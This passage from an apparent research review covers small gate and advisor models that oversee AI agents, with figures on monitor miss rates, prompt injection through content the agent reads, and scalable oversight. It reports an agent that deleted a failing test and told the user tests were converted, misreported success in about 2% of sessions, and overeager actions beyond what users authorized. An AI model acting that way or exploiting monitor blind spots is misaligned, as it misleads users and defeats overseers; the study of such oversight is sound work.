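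Testing this by rerunning whole tasks would take a lot of compute. Five extra successes in 262 tasks is a gain of about 2 percentage points, and according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of that size on 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs. With 262 tasks, it would take about 17. Comparing paired copies of a run, as Ji and colleagues did, would take less compute, with the run split whenever the shadow's score is high. Also splitting runs at randomly chosen steps would show whether a pause helps more when the shadow's score is high.

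## Small gate models that allow or block an agent's actions

A gate model decides whether each action the agent proposes will run, whereas an advisor that asks the agent to reconsider leaves the final choice to the agent. A gate's mistakes are easier to count than an advisor's, because each decision concerns a single action that was either acceptable or not.

### What a gate decides

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a how-to for developers, gives the example of a user who asks for a $45 refund on a damaged item and an agent that proposes to refund $450. Before the refund goes through, a program sends the gate model three pieces of text: the user's instruction, whatever the agent read while planning, and the proposed action. The gate outputs probabilities for the answers to five fixed questions, such as whether the action is within the scope of the task and whether it is destructive.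 Ordinary code then compares these probabilities with thresholds and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. The program keeps the user's instruction separate from what the agent read because an email or web page can contain instructions that the user never gave.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, stopping it is cheaper on average when

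$$p\,C_{\text{harm}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{harm}} + C_{\text{stop}}}$$

where *C*<sub>harm</sub> is the cost of letting a harmful action through and *C*<sub>stop</sub> is the cost of stopping a harmless one. If the first is 99 times the second, the gate should stop anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in 100 of the actions rated at 1% really is harmful. Checking that takes a great many labeled actions.

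### Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1

Two companies released models for this kind of question in autumn 2026. TypeSafe, a start-up, launched Jev in September. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) explains that a developer gives the model a description of a situation and some questions with fixed answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. This takes 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens. Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the narrow sense that it can't return an answer outside the list. It can still pick the wrong answer.

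Microsoft followed in October with Microsoft-Decision-1, which it trained from Qwen3.5-9B. Microsoft's launch post, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026), reports that the model had the highest accuracy in the company's own comparison on 36 benchmarks. A post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), gives the scores as 83.5% for Microsoft's model and 82.3% for Jev. It also says that JevBench, an independent leaderboard, ranked Microsoft's model seventh of 14, below Jev. Neither ranking helps much in choosing a gate, because both average over many kinds of question and don't give the share of harmful tool calls a model would miss.

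*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) independently tested such models on decisions in agents' work and found an average gap of 6.8 percentage points between Jev's confidence and its accuracy. That seems good enough for sending doubtful cases to a stronger model. It is much less reassuring for a threshold of 1%, although calibration could be better near zero than on average.

### Jev on 220,000 real tool calls

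Olickel (2026) ran Jev over 220,297 tool calls by agents at Southbridge, a company that uses agents for data processing and other work, and reported the results in *Models watching models*. Jev scored each call from 0 to 1, and 3,814 calls (1.73%) reached the warning threshold of 0.5. Jev flagged 14% of the calls that wrote files and 9.5% of those that edited files, but only 1.6% of shell commands. Some of the flagged edits changed plans or success criteria. These counts don't measure how many flags were justified.

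Olickel also gives Jev's scores for 18 reviewed hazards, of which it flagged 10 and missed 8. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 20% to 70%. Jev caught only three of the ten hazards labeled "document contract", which seems to cover changes to files such as those plans and success criteria. It caught seven of the eight others, which involved exposed credentials, deletions of things the agent didn't own, and actions outside the task's scope. One possible reason is that a credential is visible in the command itself, while whether an edit to a plan is harmful depends on what the plan is for.

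A lower threshold would have caught more hazards, but at a steep price. The scores in the post imply these figures:

| Warning threshold | Hazards caught, of 18 | Calls flagged, of 220,297 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the one used) | 10 | 3,814 (1.7%) |
| 0.4 | 14 | 12,005 (5.4%) |
| About 0.25 | 18 | About 61,000 (28%) |

About 1% of Jev's decisions reversed when Olickel resent the same call. He considers Jev a useful extra check "against honest model mistakes, but not against hostile intent".

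### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate gate produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. A gate that catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones would stop 90 harmful calls and 999 harmless ones.

| | Gate raises an alert | Gate allows the call |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful calls | 90 | 10 |
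| 99,900 harmless calls | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts (about 8%) are real, so reviewers see about 11 false alerts for each real one. The gate also lets 10 harmful calls through. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a gate that allowed every call would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for this one.

### Error rates of a gate in use

Anthropic has published error rates for the gate in Claude Code, its coding agent. The gate runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't a small model, but the error rates show what a much more capable gate can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about only the actions that the first flagged.

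| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. At these rates, adding the second pass would cut false alarms in the 100,000-call example from about 8,500 to about 400, but it would also let through about 17 harmful calls instead of about 7. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly twice that.

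In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. A false alarm usually doesn't stop the task, because the agent finds another way to do it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

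That person may not be a reliable safeguard. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the gate stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and people might do better if they saw only the few requests that a gate had flagged. Still, when a design sends doubtful actions to a person, that person's misses add to the total number of dangerous actions it lets through.

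Giving the gate more context seems to help it catch attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the gate with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the gate more information, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the actions that should have been stopped, 81.0% went through, partly because the product allows some routine actions without consulting the gate. On the 160 actions the gate checked, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Since it stopped harmful actions (29.7%) slightly less often than harmless ones, a block on these tasks was not evidence that an action was harmful. The study used ambiguous cases on purpose, so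 the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But ambiguous instructions are common in real work, and a gate's published miss rate may be a poor guide to how it handles them.

### Can guard models recognize permission?

Whether an action is allowed often depends on who has permission rather than on the action itself. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tests guard models on this. In one part of the benchmark, each operation appears four times, twice with valid permission and twice without, so a gate that always blocks gets half of the cases wrong. The harder part uses 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, and the correct answers come from those systems' own software.

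| Gate | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

The 9B model approved more than half of the forbidden requests. The 27B model reasoned before answering and the 9B model didn't, so size alone may not explain the difference in their results. Adding a second gate wasn't worthwhile when the first was already good. Placing Safeguard after the 27B model removed its one wrong approval but also 171 right ones.

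Some apparent successes were failures to answer. When asked for a detailed written review, the 9B model gave no usable decision on about three quarters of the 160 test cases in the first part, and the system blocked those actions by default. Counting only the harmful actions that ran would therefore have made the gate look excellent.

Microsoft-Decision-1 starts from the same 9B model, but Jing and colleagues didn't test it, and training can change a small model's performance a lot. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B gate on pairs of cases with the same history but a different next action, one safe and one unsafe. It measured performance by F1, which is high only if a gate catches most unsafe actions and most of its alarms are right. On one test of single tool calls, the trained gate scored 93.0, a 4B model from the same family without this training scored 72.6, and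 GPT-5.4 scored 90.3. Three guard models built to detect harmful text scored between 0 and 26.1, probably because a dangerous tool call may contain no harmful text.

The trained gate also worked on a larger agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Some attacks plant instructions in text the agent reads. The gate cut their success rate by 77.3%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. This is the best evidence here that a small gate can be useful. But the gate's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of harm. On a second test, which used openly harmful requests, it was 73.8% accurate, while Llama Guard, a text-based guard, was 82.2% accurate.

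False alarms can be far more common in other settings. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports rates of 18.4% for Llama Guard and 26.8% for another guard when the guards checked the plans of robots and similar agents.

### A €19 refund for a 19-cent request

In *LangChain4j Decision Models*, Eisele (2026) used a small gate model to check whether a proposed refund matched a customer's request. The customer wanted exactly 19 cents back for order 4712. The proposed call named the right order but gave the amount as 1,900 cents, or €19. The gate scored the match at 0.936, above the threshold of 0.90, so the program accepted a refund 100 times too large.

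The gate in the refund case was Tev1, an experimental 4B model inspired by Jev. The case shows that a high score can mean only that the call looks like the request, since both concern a refund, the same order and the number 19. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Jev itself can compare numbers in at least some situations. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) found that Jev avoids the tempting wrong answer to a well-known puzzle about the price of a ball by checking the listed prices against the question.

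Catching this error requires no reasoning about the agent. If the customer had entered the amount in a form, one line of code could have compared it with the amount in the call. A general limit on refunds would not have caught it, since €19 is below the €100 limit in Eisele's settings.

### Guarding a system without understanding it

Engineers have long used simple programs to guard complex ones. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design, first proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple controller known to be safe, and a monitor that switches control between them.

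Consider a warehouse cart with a top speed of 4 meters per second that can brake at 2 meters per second squared. The monitor checks it every half second. In the worst case, the cart travels at full speed until the next check and then brakes, which takes

$$v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 4 \times 0.5 + \frac{4^2}{2 \times 2} = 6 \text{ meters}$$

The complex controller can take any action while the nearest obstacle is more than 6 meters away. At 6 meters, the simple controller takes over and brakes. The monitor needs the distance to the obstacle but not the reason the cart is heading there, so the guarantee holds even if the complex controller is a neural network that no one can interpret. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a version called Black-Box Simplex is designed for controllers whose internals are unavailable. People who use commercial agents can't see the internals either.

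Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Developers write a safety rule in formal logic, such as "never enter a corridor while another robot is in it", and use a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a violation. The shield then blocks or replaces those actions during training or use, and the learner can choose any of the others.

Both methods depend on a rule that a program can check, accurate measurements, and a safe alternative. A safe alternative is often easier to find for a software agent than for a cart, because not sending a refund harms nobody immediately. But blocking an action can also do damage, for example if a gate lets an agent take money from one account and then blocks the deposit into another.

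### Which actions have checkable rules

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language-model agents in customer service. It uses 45 rules, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to cover 43 tools for retail, airline and telecom tasks. A rule might require that an order belongs to the customer, that the customer has confirmed the exact change, or that the agent has looked up a booking before cancelling it. LEANGUARD checks the rules against the company's database and a record of earlier events, so the agent can't satisfy a rule just by saying that the customer agreed.

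Five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls between them without the rules and none with them. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the system told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that could be chance. It was 68.9% when the system refused the call without explanation. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules and the database, and it covers only actions that pass through the check.

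The rules also covered only part of each company's policy. A language model acting as judge found a policy violation in 9.7% of tasks without the rules and in 6.5% with them. No forbidden calls occurred with the rules in place, so the 6.5% roughly indicates how much policy the rules left out, although the judge also makes mistakes.

A second experiment used a strict rule that let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes. In the attack runs, 13% of the blocked calls used tools whose effects the system couldn't model, such as general shell commands, so it had to refuse them whether or not they were harmful.

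Most actions have one part that a rule can check and another that needs judgement.

| Action | A rule can check | A rule can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The order's owner, the amount paid, the customer's confirmation | Whether the customer's complaint is true |
| Email | Whether the recipient is on an approved list | Whether the text reveals something confidential |
| Deleting a file | Whether the agent created it during this task | Whether someone still needs it |
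| Changing code | Whether the tests pass and protected files are unchanged | Whether the change adds a fault that no test covers |
| Shell command | Whether it is on a short list of known commands | What an unfamiliar script will do |

The left-hand checks don't need a language model, and a small model that replaces them adds errors for no benefit, as in the refund test. A small gate is more useful for the questions on the right, where the only alternatives are a person, a larger model or no check. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt Simplex to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail more from faulty reasoning than from broken hardware or explicit errors in logic. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly separates these two kinds of check in its proposed gate for changes to cloud systems. Software strictly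 enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe is still probabilistic.

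## When the steerer's limited understanding is the bottleneck

A gate can stop a forbidden refund without understanding why the agent proposed it. Most other steerers need to understand something about the task, the agent or both. A better steerer helps only if that understanding is what limits the pair's performance. The table compares the main cases so far. Gains and harms are in percentage points relative to the agent alone (for the Conductor, relative to its best worker), and the harms include those from untrained or deliberately bad steerers.

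| Steerer | What it sees | What it has that the agent lacks | Can the agent ignore it? | Best gain | Worst harm | Equal computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor trained by reward (Asawa and colleagues) | The task; sometimes a first attempt or recent actions | Users' preferences; experience of which advice worked | Yes | +18.4 (taxes); more in matching users' preferences | −12.8 (taxes, untrained) | No |
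| Advisor trained on failures (Koyluoglu) | The question | Lessons from the agent's past mistakes | Yes | +19.4 (perfect purchases in shopping, 4B agent); +3.7 (finance, frontier agent) | −4.2 (hardest database questions, 4B agent) | Roughly, and only in finance: +0.6 over the high-effort setting |
| Conductor (Nielsen and colleagues) | The question and a numbered list of workers | Experience of which workers do well at what | Partly | +6.8 (coding, restricted workers) | None reported | Partly |
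| Orchestrator-8B (Su and colleagues) | The task, the results so far, and each model's description and price | Experience of which model to call, and when | Partly | +2.5 (customer service) | −5.4 (same test, untrained) | Yes: it cost less than the agent alone |
| Weaker models that shift word choices (Zhang and colleagues; Fei and colleagues) | The text so far | Extra training, such as in long reasoning | No | +5.8 (coding) | −9.2 (dates) | Partly |
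| Failure predictor (Vasudev and colleagues) | The agent's actions and results | Patterns from earlier failed runs | A warning, yes; an undone action, no | +2.8 (household tasks) | −39.3 (multi-fact questions, with warnings written by the agent's own model) | Same limit on actions |
| Weak critic (Jin and colleagues) | The question and the first answer | Nothing identified | It must answer again, but can keep its answer | +10.5 (following instructions, one attempt) | −6.6 (science, four attempts, worst critiques) | No: two answers against one |
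| Shadow (Wang and colleagues) | The agent's actions so far | A record of its own failures | It must reconsider, but can carry on | +5.8 (desktop tasks), mostly not due to the shadow | None reported | No |
| 4B gate (Zheng and colleagues) | The history and the proposed action | Training on pairs of safe and unsafe actions | No | 77.3% fewer successful attacks | −2.8 (ordinary tasks) | Not relevant |

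The three largest gains in task success, on shopping, taxes and following instructions, come from experiments that did not control for the amount of computation. The gains are much smaller where the comparison is fairer on cost, at 0.6 points for Koyluoglu's finance advisor and at most 2.5 points for Orchestrator-8B.

### Four points of failure

A steerer can fail because it has nothing to add, because it can't tell when the agent needs help, because its help is wrong, or because the agent handles good help badly. The recovery rate *r* combines all four. If *h* is the share of failing tasks in which the steerer steps in, *c* is the chance that its help is then both useful and correct, and *u* is the chance that the agent makes good use of such help, then

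$$r = h \times c \times u$$

Suppose a steerer steps in on 80% of failing tasks, gives useful and correct help half the time, and the agent makes good use of that help half the time. The recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Perfect detection of failures would raise it only to 25%, while perfect help would raise it to 40%. A larger steerer might detect more failures and give better help, but neither improvement will raise the recovery rate much if the agent rarely makes good use of the help.

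No study in the table measured all three factors, so assigning a case to one point of failure takes some judgement. Several cases show signs of more than one.

### Nothing to add

The two trained advisors are the best examples of this bottleneck. On MATH-500, Asawa and colleagues' advisor had no useful advice for an agent that already had extensive training in mathematics. Koyluoglu's database advisor had no access to the schema, so it had to guess which tables a question needed, the same inference the agent got wrong. In finance, a few fixed sentences produced most of the gain without an advisor.

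*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) reports a similar limit when one model writes a draft and another reviews it. A weak model's draft added little to what a stronger reviewer could do alone. Good drafts from a stronger model helped a weaker reviewer, but drafts from one model that got only 18% of its answers right were of little use to its reviewer.

Developers can partly check for this problem before training an advisor. Koyluoglu suggests checking that the agent succeeds on some training tasks and fails on others, that many tasks have reliable grades, and that the failures are the kind advice could fix. If the advice needs specific facts, the advisor must also be able to find them in what it reads.

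### Not knowing when to step in

The shadow only chose when Claude Opus 5 should reconsider, and its score was barely better than guessing at identifying bad steps. Gates also depend on this kind of judgment, because their only job is to decide when to step in. In one test, the untrained 9B gate approved more than half of the forbidden requests.

Making the gate larger doesn't always solve this. Claude Code's gate runs on a much more capable model, yet on tasks with unclear permissions it stopped harmful actions slightly less often than harmless ones. It lacked information about what the user had authorized, which even a more capable model can't reliably infer from an ambiguous request.

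### Wrong help

A coordinator gives wrong help when it picks the wrong worker. Fugu apparently did this on software repair, where it scored ten points below its best worker. A model that shifts the agent's word choices gives wrong help when it favors the wrong word, and the agent cannot reject the shift.

Jin and colleagues' results for Phi-4 on the GPQA science questions are direct evidence that bad content from the weak critic does damage.

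| Critique | Questions solved within four attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7% |
| A new critique for each attempt | 77.3% |
| One critique chosen at random and used for all four attempts | 72.2% |
| One critique chosen because it had spoiled a right answer, where there was one | 68.2% |

Using one critique four times probably makes the answers less varied, which would lower the score even if the critique were sound. The 4-point difference between the last two rows is better evidence about the critique's quality, since both reuse a single critique.

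Training can correct a steerer's bad advice without making the steerer larger. In the coding experiments of Asawa and colleagues, an untrained advisor made the agent faster but cut the share of issues it resolved from 61.2% to 52.6%. With a trained advisor of the same size, the agent kept most of the speed-up and again resolved 61.2% of issues.

### Good help that the agent handles badly

In the main example, the failure predictor, even perfect prediction would have improved results little, so most of the limit lies in what the agents did after an interruption. Vasudev and colleagues report that GLM-4.7 recovered from 25% of interventions and MiniMax-M2.1 from only 12%. The predictor's timing was also poor, so this case's assignment to a bottleneck is the least certain.

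This is the only one of the four failures that doesn't come from the steerer's limited understanding of the task. A steerer that knew the agent better could still avoid some of the harm by leaving MiniMax alone. A small pilot can supply that knowledge, so it doesn't require a large model.

### A reviewer built on the same model as the agent

The cases so far differ in so many ways that it's hard to isolate the effect of the steerer's ability. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which one copy of a model does the task and a second copy reviews each step before it runs, either letting it through or replacing it. The reviewer and agent are therefore always equally capable, but the paper repeats the test with four models of different strength.

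The researchers tested the reviewer with and without guidance made up of procedures, checks and notes on common mistakes. Another model, Kimi K3, produced this guidance by studying the failures of the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers also tested the guidance without a reviewer, by building it into the tools, instructions and automatic checks around the agent.

The hardest test was a chemistry task in which the agent must predict the ingredients for making a given molecule. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that each model solved in a single run, with the strongest model first.

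| Model | Alone | Guidance built in as code | Reviewer without guidance | Reviewer with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 66 | 53 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 | 56 | 30 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 58 | 32.3 | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | 48 | 12 | 36 |

Compared with building the guidance in as code, using a reviewer raised scores by 1 and 4 points for the two strongest models, but lowered them by 1 point for the third and 12 for the weakest. Ye and colleagues conclude that review needs a sufficiently capable model and that the weakest model's edits did more harm than good. But even the weakest model solved 20 more problems with a guided reviewer than alone, so its edits were harmful only compared with building the same guidance in as code. With one run of 100 problems, the differences of 1 and 4 points could easily be chance, and even the 12-point loss is uncertain.

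The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, but its problem was more likely that its replacements were wrong than that it failed to recognize when help was needed. Frequent replacement can work well if the replacements are good. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced 88% of the 9B model's steps on other problems of the same kind, and the pair solved 59% of those problems. The 9B model alone solved only 12% of the test problems.

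Guidance raised scores far more than review alone did. Across this task and two others, the two strongest models averaged 68.6% alone, 69.2% with an unguided reviewer and 81.1% with a guided one. Both reviewers checked every step, so the extra check can't explain most of the gain. On one of the other tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% alone, and the guided reviewer didn't improve its score.

Notes based on a 9B model's failures helped much stronger models, which is encouraging for small steerers. But some of the notes covered conventions, such as the exact notation the grader accepts, and a model doesn't need to be good at chemistry to pass those on. The researchers also didn't test a weak reviewer with a strong agent, the pairing closest to the cases in this report.

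### Fixed procedures and optional help

A steerer that can't tell when help is needed may impose the same procedure on every step. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects strong agents. In the main experiment, an agent follows written directions through a simulated building. Working alone, it has a forward-facing camera and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

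The researchers also placed the same models inside SmartWay and O2C-Nav, two existing workflows that fix when to query the model and what to do with each answer. These runs test a fixed procedure, not a small model. A separate experiment comes closer to small-model steering. In it, a specialized model looks in all directions and proposes places to go next, called waypoints. The agent could move only by choosing a waypoint in one version, but was free to ignore them in another.

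| Agent (% of 100 routes completed) | Alone | SmartWay / O2C-Nav | Waypoints imposed | Waypoints optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 5 | not tested | 43 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 49 / 54 | 67 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0 | not tested | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | not tested | 70 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 65 / 69 | 83.7 | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 62 / 62 | 81 | 83 |

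The workflows raised GPT-5.5's score by 3 and 8 points but lowered Opus 5.5's by 17 and 13. Imposing waypoints alone didn't hurt Opus 5.5, so the loss probably came from the rest of the fixed procedure. The workflow results come from single runs, but losses of 13 to 21 points for the two strongest agents are too large to dismiss as chance.

The waypoint results show more directly that imposed waypoints from the same steerer help less as the agent improves. They added 38 points for the 4B agent, 21 for GPT-5.5 and almost nothing for the three strongest agents. Making the waypoints optional helped Opus 5 by about 7 points and Opus 5.5 by about 3. Opus 5.5 also used 41% fewer model calls and cost 12% less, so extra computation can't explain its gain, although chance might. Haiku 5.5 did better when the waypoints were imposed, perhaps because it was worse at deciding when to use them.

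### As the agent improves

As with the failure predictor, a better agent leaves any steerer fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. Suppose *r* is 20% and *d* is 5%. If the agent fails half of its tasks, the steerer raises its success rate by 7.5 percentage points, but if the agent fails a tenth of them, the steerer lowers the rate by 2.5 points. In practice, a better agent will also change *r* and *d*. Its remaining failures are likely to be harder, which lowers *r*, but it may also be better at ignoring bad advice, which lowers *d*.

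This suggests that small steerers will gradually stop being useful, but Asawa and colleagues' transfer results are more mixed. On Kalamang translation, the advisor's gain fell from 12.7 points with GPT-4o mini to 1.6 with GPT-5. This is partly because GPT-5 had less room to improve, since a human expert scored only 51.6. But the advisor also closed a smaller share of the gap to the expert, 30% for GPT-5 compared with 69% for GPT-4o mini, because GPT-5 already knew most of what the advisor could tell it.

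On taxes, the gain from steering rose from 12 points with GPT-4.1 mini to 18.4 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is more capable in general, but without steering it scored only 2.4 points higher on this task, so it had almost as many mistakes left to correct. The prompt already contained the full tax instructions, so the agents probably needed to know where they tended to misapply the rules. The difference between the two gains is fewer than two test problems, too few to show that stronger agents benefit more. The result does show that a wider capability gap doesn't necessarily eliminate the gain.

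Users' preferences are a clearer case of missing information. On the personalization tasks, GPT-5 earned 40% to 60% of the maximum reward alone and at least 85% with the advisor. However capable the agent becomes, it needs some source for the fact that Matei wants a 10-word review.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that, in weak-to-strong training, a strong model gained more from a weak teacher when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. The remaining correlation suggests that differences in what the models know matter apart from the accuracy gap, although the evidence is about training, not steering at runtime.

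Help that makes up for the agent's lack of skill is therefore likely to lose its value as agents improve, but supplying missing information can stay useful for longer, until someone gives the agent that information directly.

### Does a regulator have to match what it regulates?

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, can seem to rule out a small steerer. One is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. In Ashby's setting, a regulator faces disturbances and has a set of responses, and each combination of the two leads to an outcome.

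Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

With 12 disturbances and three responses, the regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances. By assumption, those four lead to four different outcomes, so the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below four. To hold the outcome constant, it would need 12 responses.

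A steerer doesn't need a separate response for every way the agent can go wrong if one response can deal with many of them. A gate, for example, can stop both a wrong refund and a password leak by blocking the action. It can therefore prevent many different harms with only two responses, allow and block, provided it recognizes them and it is safe for the agent not to act.

The law is more of an obstacle when different failures need different repairs. The failure predictor gave the same warning for every kind of mistake, so the agent had to work out the repair itself. Koyluoglu's finance advisor could choose from four strategies and combine 103 directives. Even when the repairs differ, the steerer needs responses only for problems the agent doesn't handle alone. If the agent can deal with 90 of 100 kinds of problem, the steerer has to cover the other ten and avoid interfering with the rest.

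The other result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. People often summarize it as the claim that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. The theorem proves something much more limited, and it does not imply that a steerer must contain a copy of the agent's abilities.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always respond in the same way to the same state of the system, because choosing randomly between different outcomes adds unpredictability. For example, if a regulator produces one outcome 60% of the time and another 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Shifting the split to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits. The "model" in the theorem is just the rule that links each state to a response.

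That rule can treat many different states as the same. An advisor with five users can recommend the right length for a review using only five entries, each pairing a name with a number of words, without any information about *Frankenstein* or how to write well. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the system's state, so it leaves open whether a small model can infer that state from a long record of an agent's actions. Outcomes can also be predictable without being good, as when an agent fails every task.

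Neither result shows that a steerer must be as capable as the agent, but it must be able to distinguish situations that need different responses. How hard this is varies greatly between tasks. A steerer can identify a user's preferred length from their name alone, and can catch a refund of the wrong amount by comparing two numbers. But to correct a database query, it may have to work out which tables the question refers to, which is most of the task itself.

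## What the evidence means for scalable oversight and trusted monitors

In most of the experiments so far, the agent is trying to do the task its user set. It can use good advice and discard bad advice, and it usually gives an honest account of what went wrong. Oversight can't rely on any of this, because it also has to work when an agent has misunderstood its aims or is pursuing different ones.

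In one everyday coding session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misreported success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Advice about how to convert tests might have prevented the original failure, but discovering the false claim required comparing the agent's report with the files.

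An agent's aims also affect how well an overseer's error rate predicts the share of harmful actions it will miss. Suppose an overseer misses 5% of harmful actions overall but half of those of one particular kind. About 5% of an agent's harmful actions get through if they are random mistakes, but nearly half do if its aims lead it mostly to that one kind. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) makes the related point that oversight can change the evidence it depends on. Error rates measured on cooperative agents are therefore likely to be too low for uncooperative ones.

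### Is checking easier than doing?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) explains that scalable oversight began as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision in training. The term later came to mean supervising more capable systems. Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on checking work being easier than doing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication.

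Several imperfect checks can together be fairly strong. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 20% for each check, regardless of the earlier results, a false claim passes three checks at most 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The calculation fails without that condition, because three checks that miss the same false claims are little better than one.

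Much of what agents produce is hard to check. An agent can write a plausible market report in minutes, while confirming its claims might take a person days. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that human oversight is most strained on tasks like this, which are easy to perform but hard to verify.

Companies already use AI models as monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). But *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using more elaborate scalable oversight methods, such as debate between models, in production. The evidence on those methods comes mainly from experiments.

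### How success changes with the capability gap

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of the capability gap is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

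$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

where the two *E*s are ratings in that particular game. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure general capability by having people choose between two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. In the game, an easier role can make up for a gap in general capability. Suppose the overseer's role is easy enough to put it 400 points ahead of an equally capable opponent. If game ratings rise point for point with general capability, an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent on Chatbot Arena would still win half of the games.

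Engels and colleagues measured how ratings changed in four games, then used the fitted trends to estimate the overseer's success against a model rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's job | As models become more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
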